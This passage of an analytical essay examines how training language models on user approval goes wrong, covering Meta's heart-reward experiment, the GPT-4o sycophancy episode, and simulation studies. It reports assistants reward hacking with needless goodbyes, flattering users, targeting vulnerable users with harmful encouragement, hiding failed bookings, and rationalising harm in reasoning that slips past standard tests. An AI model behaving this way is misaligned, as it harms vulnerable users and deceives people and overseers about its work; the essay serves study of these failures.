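Meta did test the effect on users. Han and colleagues turned P[Love], their predictor of heart reactions, into a reward model and used it to train Llama3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, based on expert annotators' comparisons of replies. For each prompt, the language model wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Training ran for about 10,000 steps.

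The team trained three versions, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. An A/B test then collected at least a million prompts for each version.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in real hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
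| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training on predicted hearts clearly increased the number of real hearts, so the narrowest version of the fourth premise held. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

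The absolute effect was small. With the higher weight, hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies, so the evidence that users were more pleased comes from about 280 extra hearts per million. The changes in behaviour affected many more people. Both heart-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?", as the version without the heart reward.

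Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of this score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. Differences in points are easier to interpret because the helpfulness model used the Bradley–Terry loss, under which a gap of *d* points implies that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring reply with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*)). A typical gap of 0.07 points implies that they would prefer the version without the heart reward 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 points implies 56%. The second loss is noticeable but not severe, although an average can hide a few replies that became much worse.

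### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

The farewells came from the training data, where messages containing "bye" got hearts twice as often as average. P[Love] learned this correlation, but not that the conversation had usually gone well before the farewell or that the user was already leaving.

After training, the assistant said goodbye even outside the circumstances that had made a farewell welcome. In one example, a user greeted the assistant, and the heart-trained version answered that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the higher weight said goodbye after almost every message. Follow-up questions became rarer for the same reason, since a question keeps the conversation open.

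Farewells containing "bye" can explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. The share of messages with these farewells rose by 2.1 percentage points. If they still got twice the average number of hearts, that would raise total hearts by about 2%, but the total rose by 28%. Other closing phrases may have added more, but most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone. A developer who removed every needless "bye" would therefore keep most of the extra hearts, along with any other faults from the warmer tone.

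Han and colleagues reported visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, where the farewells became repetitive. But more than half of the rise in "bye" had already happened at a weight of 0.1. The model trained at that weight had the same fault, but it was harder to notice in individual replies.

### Predicted hearts and observed hearts

The average P[Love] score rose by about 18% in the lighter version and 33% in the heavier one, while real hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. P[Love] ranked the three versions correctly but overstated both gains, as one would expect when its own scores were used for selection.

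The overstatement could still be due to chance, since the reported 95% intervals for the real increases (0.7% to 18.7% and 18.7% to 37.4%) each include the predicted increase. The extra hearts in P[Love]'s training data also affect the scores used for the predicted averages, so correcting each score before averaging could change the percentages.

The intervals are probably too narrow, because Meta randomised users but the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Some people give many hearts and most give none, so a million prompts from a smaller number of users contain less information than a million from different people. If each user sent ten prompts and each user's outcomes had a correlation of 0.05 with one another, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as large, and the interval for the lighter version would run from about −1% to 21%. The 28% rise is much more secure,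 because its interval would have to be three times as wide to reach zero.

### Rewarding hearts only for helpful replies

Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. In their experiment, each reward model had its own set of prompts, so no other reward model was used to check whether the replies that scored highest for predicted hearts were also helpful.

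Suppose a user says hello and the four candidates have these scores:

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Predicted heart |
|---|---|---|
| Asks what the user needs | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| Greets the user warmly and offers help | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| Greets the user briefly | 1.3 | 0.03 |
| Says goodbye | 0.4 | 0.09 |

The goodbye has the most predicted hearts, so selecting by hearts alone picks it. If replies must also have a helpfulness score of at least 1.2, the warm greeting is picked instead. A goodbye could still be picked when the user is leaving, because it would then be helpful. A weighted sum of hearts and helpfulness gives less protection against unhelpful replies, since a large enough gain in hearts can make up for any loss of helpfulness.

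The team left this remedy for future work. Once a reply passes the threshold, extra helpfulness brings no further reward on those prompts, so training may let good answers get worse until they only just pass. Selection will also favour replies that the helpfulness model overrates. The remedy should work well against needless farewells, which annotators can easily recognise as unhelpful, but offers less protection against pleasant answers whose faults annotators miss.

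*CharacterFlywheel* describes a more cautious approach for Meta's character chatbots. Meta built models to predict five user reactions, including hearts, but eventually used only the ones that predicted whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue within ten minutes. These predictions helped select replies for the training data, while annotators' preferences supplied the main reward. Meta also compared finished versions using a second preference model that was not used in training. This can expose a version that exploits quirks of the first model, but it would miss errors that both models learned from the same annotators.

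### When a model learns from polite users

Meta tested each version after training it. A model that keeps learning from its own users has no pause for testing, and a few misread reactions can shape everything it does next. *Learning through Discernment*, from November 2026, tested this kind of continual learning with small language models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day, a simulated user reacted, and a judge decided which attempts the model would learn from that night. The paper covers 127 runs, the longest lasting a year.

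Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop. Before training, the models scored 13 out of 100 on shopping tasks they had not practised. Models trained with replies scored on the true outcome reached 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work averaged 55 after one week and 27 after two. Five models that judged themselves with the user's words in view continued training for a year and ended at an average of 5.

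A separate judge model, which read the user's reactions, did better with simulated users who stated their verdicts plainly. The next experiment used more realistic users, who answered vaguely and gave up politely. Three of five runs collapsed on the first day, after the models learned from one to three failures that the judge had mistaken for successes. In one such failure, the model bought nothing, the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt the top score.

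This kind of error reinforces itself. A model that learns not to buy anything disappoints more shoppers, who thank it politely and leave, and the judge may accept those attempts too. The model's mistakes produced more of the reactions that the judge misclassified. The judge's settings never changed, so the model had not learned to deceive it.

An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but by day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. Few of their lessons were failures, but they had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for models trained on the true outcome. The paper does not establish whether the small number of lessons caused the decline.

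Reading reactions correctly did not help when users could not see the result. In τ²-bench, a customer service test, the customer sees the conversation but not the company's database, so an agent can earn sincere thanks for changing the wrong booking. Failures made up 80% of the conversations the improved judge accepted. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. It also fell to 13% when the model learned only from true successes, mostly on airline tasks, so misleading thanks explain only part of the loss.

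All the users were simulated, and the WebShop models mostly learned to complete a purchase. The labelling guide for the improved judge also included an example very close to the polite farewell that the earlier judge had misread. The exact rates are weak evidence about larger assistants with real customers. But the τ²-bench failure doesn't depend on the size of the model, because no judge can learn something from a user's reaction if the user didn't know it.

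### Predicting the reaction to a draft

Predicted reactions are safer to use when they only prompt the assistant to reconsider its reply and success is measured separately. *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, from October 2026, trained Qwen3-8B to work this way on maths, coding and writing tasks. The assistant writes a hidden draft and predicts the user's response. If fixed rules find a sign of dissatisfaction in the prediction, such as "wrong", "still" or a question mark, the assistant revises the draft, up to three times.

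The training reward was the task result, such as a correct answer or the share of software tests passed, minus a small penalty for taking up the user's time. It did not depend on predicted approval, so an assistant that always predicted a delighted user would skip its revisions and earn less if its drafts were poor. A second training objective taught the assistant to match the replies of a user simulated by the larger model Qwen3-32B.

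| Training | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward with ordinary replies | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Drafts and revisions, no training in prediction | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Drafts and revisions, with training in prediction | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

Maths scores are the percentage of problems solved, coding scores the percentage of tests passed, and writing scores measure overlap with a reference text. Comparison with the first row overstates the method's benefit in coding and writing, because that assistant stopped after its first draft and never used the feedback. Compared with the second row, a fairer baseline, training in prediction added 1.8 points in maths, 4.1 in coding and 1.1 in writing. The maths and coding gains are small compared with their margins of error, but the training also helped in all three subjects when the researchers removed the penalty for taking up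 the user's time. It reduced the number of replies the user had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

The predictions also improved. On a scale where 100 means the predicted and actual replies use the same words, coding predictions scored 43.8 with the extra training and 12.8 without it. Maths predictions reached only 19.7, perhaps because guessing which step of a long solution a user will object to is harder.

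The simulated users were unusually good critics. In maths, they had reference information to judge answers against, and their wording was regular enough for simple rules to work. The rules flagged dissatisfaction in 95.6% of their replies to wrong answers and 19.6% of their replies to right ones. A real user who believes a wrong answer will not object to it, and one who gives up politely may use none of the listed phrases. An assistant that learned to predict such users' reactions accurately would therefore leave the drafts that most needed revision unchanged.

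## Flattery and manipulation learned from user approval

An assistant that Meta trained on predicted heart reactions said goodbye at odd moments, a fault anyone reading its replies could see. Flattery is harder to catch because the people who receive it often like it, so an A/B test that counts likes can make a worse assistant look like a success. The third and fourth premises then both fail, as they did when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

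### How the GPT-4o update reached users

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. The fullest account of the update is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI first fine-tunes its chat models on examples of good replies and then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Some measure whether a reply is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it.

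The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The account gives no weights for these signals, but an invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores the critical reply to Dana 0.1 higher than the flattering one, and a signal based on ratings scores the flattering reply 0.3 higher. If *w* is the weight on ratings and 1 − *w* the weight on the primary signal, the flattering reply leads by

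0.3*w* − 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.4*w* − 0.1

The flattering reply scores higher than the critical one once *w*, the weight on ratings, exceeds 0.25. If one change moves 15% of the weight to ratings, the critical reply still leads by 0.04. After a second such change, the flattering reply leads by 0.02, and training favours flattery from then on.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and its A/B tests suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against the favourable results, and it decided to release the update.

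The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the updated model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

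*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In the A/B test of several candidate versions, users preferred the replies of one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

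After HH became public, many users complained about it. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". These complaints are consistent with the A/B test, which measured average behaviour that a vocal minority hardly affects. Users may also tire of compliments they liked at first.

### How much the ratings contributed

OpenAI writes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this probably amplified the shift, but it also says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It names memory as another possible contributor because it has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though not in general. In its account, OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would be the clearest way to separate the causes.

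Other descriptions are blunter. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to the Times, teams that examined HH concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

The April ratings signal can't fully explain the sycophancy, because the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the time that the last couple of updates both had the problem. Ratings may still have contributed to it in the restored version, since OpenAI said in its first statement that it regularly uses thumbs feedback to shape its models.

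OpenAI also does not describe how it turned ratings into a reward. Reinforcement learning scores new replies that no user has seen, so the company probably used a feedback model, as Meta did with P[Love]. Such a model could have overrated flattery, or it could have predicted correctly that users would like it. The A/B results favour the second explanation and, if so, a more accurate model would not have prevented the flattery.

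Choices between pairs of replies show how strongly people favour agreement in general. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to grade, on a seven-step scale, how far each reply agreed with the user. It covered three public collections of human choices: HH-RLHF, with judgements by crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, with votes by users of a public website; and Community Alignment, with judgements by annotators in five countries.

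| Collection | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak, and much of it was harmless because the user was right. It was stronger in some cases where the user was wrong. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the preferred reply in Chatbot Arena was more agreeable than the other reply 23 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. In Community Alignment, the preferred reply was less agreeable 2 points more often. Chatbot Arena's voters are more like people who press a thumbs button, since they judge replies to their own messages.

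The effect of a weak preference can grow if training keeps rewarding it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rewards from an AI judge that followed written criteria. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, they compared criteria that rewarded the value with criteria that rewarded its opposite. After 10 training steps, models rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately only 0.3 percentage points more often than models rewarded for the opposites. The gap grew at every checkpoint and reached 3 points after 1,000 steps. The researchers had picked values likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values gave mixed results, so the experiment shows that training can amplify such a bias but not how common the bias is.

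### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions and let volunteers try some versions early. These are all checks on a finished model. OpenAI's first statement also promised to change training by revising how it uses feedback, "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

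How well that works depends on how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction. One possible measure is return visits, and OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. But users had come back to HH more often, so this measure would have favoured releasing it. Asking people weeks later whether particular advice had helped them would be a better check. The same statement says OpenAI has "changed how we use feedback" and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but gives no details.

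OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These reductions are large, but a model trained against a sycophancy grader may partly learn what that grader overlooks, and the card does not say whether OpenAI used a different grader for the tests.

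Penalising sycophancy makes an assistant less flattering without changing which replies users reward, and OpenAI still learns from users' preferences. GPT-5 launched with a router that chooses which of several models answers each message. OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include how often users prefer its responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

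### Training on a simulated user's ratings

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode can't show what training on approval does by itself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had isolated this effect in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Their assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. It talked to simulated users in four settings, starting from about 130,000 situations written by another language model.

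A language model also supplied the ratings, scoring each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers weighted the possible ratings by their probabilities, as WildReward does with its four levels. The assistant therefore learned from predicted ratings throughout, but unlike P[Love], the model predicting them had not learned from real users' ratings of the assistant.

In each round, the researchers collected 160 conversations per environment. They treated the highest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They trained the assistant on these examples with KTO and repeated the process until the scores stopped rising.

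| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | An apparently successful booking, when the booking tool had failed out of the user's sight | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A good experience after a risky step the user had been unsure about | Leave out the risks, so that more users took the step |
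| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original assistant had mostly behaved well. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction wanted to take medication from work and sell it. The trained assistant described this as borrowing and called the plan clever. In the booking setting, users gave poor ratings when they heard about an error, so the assistant stopped mentioning errors.

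The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so it was not specific to Llama. Adding safety data to the training and filtering out harmful examples only partly helped.

### Flattering only those who reward it

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful reply. That assumption is reasonable for bookings, because nobody can see a hidden error, but most people who ask for help with an addiction don't want encouragement to continue. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. They call users "gameable" if an assistant can win good ratings from them by harmful means. The assistant received a profile of each user, which described gameable users as dependent on the chatbot or easily persuaded by it, and other users as independent.

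Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The way training examples were selected probably contributed, because a small group can have a large influence on training if it gives the highest ratings. At 2%, about three of every 160 conversations involve a gameable user. If the assistant flatters all three and they give it top ratings, they supply about a third of the ten positive examples.

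The profile made this targeting possible. Suppose gameable users rate a flattering reply 3 points above an honest one, and everyone else rates it 3 points below. An assistant that knows nothing about the user gets the best average rating by being honest with everybody, because only 2% of users prefer flattery. Now suppose the context contains a certain clue for 90% of gameable users and 1% of other users. Among 10,000 people, 180 of the 200 gameable users and 98 of the other 9,800 show the clue. Someone with the clue has a 65% chance of being gameable (180 out of 278), so the assistant gets higher ratings on average by flattering all 278, including the 98 who wanted an honest answer.

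The average rating across all 10,000 users would rise by 0.025 points on the ten-point scale, so a developer watching the average would not notice that 278 people got worse advice.

The assistant can also learn whom to flatter from a clue unrelated to vulnerability. In one variation, gameable users had profiles that associated them with red, for example through a lucky red armband, while other users' profiles associated them with blue. The assistant learned to flatter the gameable users, and it did so faster than when their profiles described them as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may make a model more careful at first.

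Removing the profile did not prevent targeting either. When the user's message gave only a faint hint, the assistant had difficulty telling the groups apart after one message but not after two. In another variation, both groups opened with identical messages, so the assistant could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. These variations used equal numbers of both groups, which makes learning easier than when only 2% of users are gameable.

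A record of how a user rates replies can improve a feedback model's predictions, as the benchmark of personal rating histories showed, but it can also make flattery more targeted. If Dana's history shows that she gives hearts to encouragement, a model with access to it will correctly predict that she is more likely to like the flattering reply. Training on that prediction teaches the assistant to flatter people like Dana. Paid annotators are harder to target because the assistant usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply.

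In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) have already trained assistants on real conversations, using a reward model that takes the user's long-term history into account. This history can help an assistant learn that one person wants short answers and another wants worked examples. It can also show which users reward flattery, and a reward model that only predicts reactions has no basis for treating that preference differently from the others.

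### Current models and user profiles

Many current models agree more with users when given information about them, even without training on those users' ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written for invented users. Each message contained a claim, and they measured how often the model agreed when it should have corrected or questioned the user. Their automatic grader matched people's judgements in about 92% of cases.

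| Added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +7.0 points |
| The same profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 points |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| Long technical conversation only | −1.5 points |

All 14 models inappropriately agreed with the user more often when the user's own profile came just before the message. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, so the effect is avoidable. Another user's profile made little difference, so the models seem to respond to how well the profile fits the message, not just to the presence of personal details. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) as finding a similar effect from earlier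 conversations and memory profiles.

The experiment makes Williams and colleagues' result more plausible, because a developer who trains on ratings often starts with a model that already adjusts its agreement to the user, so training only has to strengthen that tendency. The experiment doesn't show how often memory leads to bad advice in practice, since it used invented people and messages designed to invite agreement.

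### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran their trained assistants through two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first sycophancy test checks whether the assistant changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and the second checks whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user says they like it. The toxicity test has the assistant complete unfinished sentences. Scores often barely changed, even when all the users in training had been gameable. When only 2% of the users had been gameable, the assistant trained on therapy conversations scored the same as the original assistant.

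These tests never trigger the behaviour because they check for different failures, and none includes a troubled user whose profile says they trust the chatbot completely. The behaviour was not confined to its original setting, though. The assistant trained on action advice, for example, also lied about bookings.

Reading the assistant's reasoning was also an unreliable check. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the model usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it reasoned that a user trying to stay off methamphetamine needed the drug to keep his job. When the same user had a different character description, it reasoned that he should avoid a relapse.

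A better test is to send the assistant the same message with different user histories and check whether the substance of the advice changes. Some differences are appropriate, since a beginner and an expert need different explanations. But an unrealistic sales estimate is unrealistic whether or not the user likes encouragement. The histories should come from the users whose feedback the developer trains on, because nobody can guess in advance which details will affect the advice.

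### Whether the simulation was too easy

One objection is that Williams and colleagues built users who reward harm and then found that the assistant learned to harm them. Some details were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users in the action-advice setting had a good experience whenever they took the harmful step. Llama-3-8B also played both the assistant and most of the users, so the assistant may have learned what gets approval from Llama rather than from people.

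The researchers reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. They argue that since 2% of users was enough to produce it, the result matters if a small minority of real people sometimes reward harmful replies. There is good evidence for such a minority, including the high ratings that Claude users gave to potentially disempowering conversations. The argument is strongest for therapy talk, the only setting where they tested the 2% mixture, and for bookings, where the problem comes from what users can't see.

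The evidence from simulated users is weaker on how easily a model learns manipulative behaviour, because those users rated every conversation, whereas real users seldom press a rating button. If a million replies bring 1,000 ratings and 2% of them come from gameable users, the developer has only 20 such ratings, spread over many subjects. A feedback model might not learn to recognise gameable users from so few examples. It would have a better chance if it learned from typed reactions, which are far more common, or if gameable users rated more often than others.

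Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real users, which would have been expensive and, in these settings, ethically questionable. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to train on user feedback. These cases are weak evidence, because the platforms offered emotional companionship and might have had the same problem with any training method.

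### A replication with eleven models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the four settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. For each model, the researchers measured how much more harmful its replies to gameable users became than its replies to others. In the table, a positive correlation with size means larger models targeted gameable users more. The last column uses scores from a sycophancy test run before this training, with higher scores being safer.

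| Setting | Correlation with model size | Correlation with earlier sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 | +0.31 |
| Action advice | +0.81 | −0.87 |
| Political questions | +0.72 | −0.57 |

Targeting appeared again, but larger models were safer in therapy talk and more harmful in the other two settings. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the difference to how each setting presented the user. In therapy talk, the assistant played a therapist and had a profile that explicitly described the user as vulnerable, and larger models responded with more care. In action advice, the only clue was how much the user's message seemed to seek approval. Larger models detected this better and gave approval-seeking users the encouragement they wanted. When the researchers gave action advice the same role and profile as therapy talk and removed the signs of approval-seeking from the user's message,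 the results moved towards those for therapy talk.

This is bad news for developers who expect more capable models to solve the problem, because real users are seldom labeled as vulnerable. However, the models were small by current standards, and the trend may not continue in larger ones.

The earlier sycophancy test predicted well which models would target users in action advice. With only 11 models, its correlations in the other two settings could be due to chance. A developer can therefore use such a test to choose a safer starting model in some cases, but a good score before training is weak evidence of how the model will behave after training in a different setting.

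Safety training protected against exploitation in therapy conversations. Two seven-billion-parameter models without it became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no targeting. The training method probably also affected the results. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a harmful reply could be reinforced only if it was among those five. Williams and colleagues took the extremes from 160 conversations, so even a rare harmful reply could become a positive example. A company that picks its best-rated conversations from millions would be closer to the second method.

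A language model again supplied all the ratings, which agreed poorly with those of a second language model. Three people checked the harmfulness scores and agreed with the automatic grader almost as well as with one another. The replication is therefore better evidence of what the models learned than of whether real users would have taught them the same thing.

Experiments with people support parts of the mechanism. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) summarises research in which GPT-4 argued more persuasively in debates when it had personal information about its opponent, although tailoring political messages to the reader added little. In another experiment, Sabour and colleagues gave advisers built on GPT-4o a hidden objective, and the odds that participants would choose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold. If 20% of people would otherwise have chosen that option, 56% to 67%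 would choose it after such a rise. The participants still rated the advisers as helpful, so a feedback model trained on their ratings would have favoured the misleading advice.
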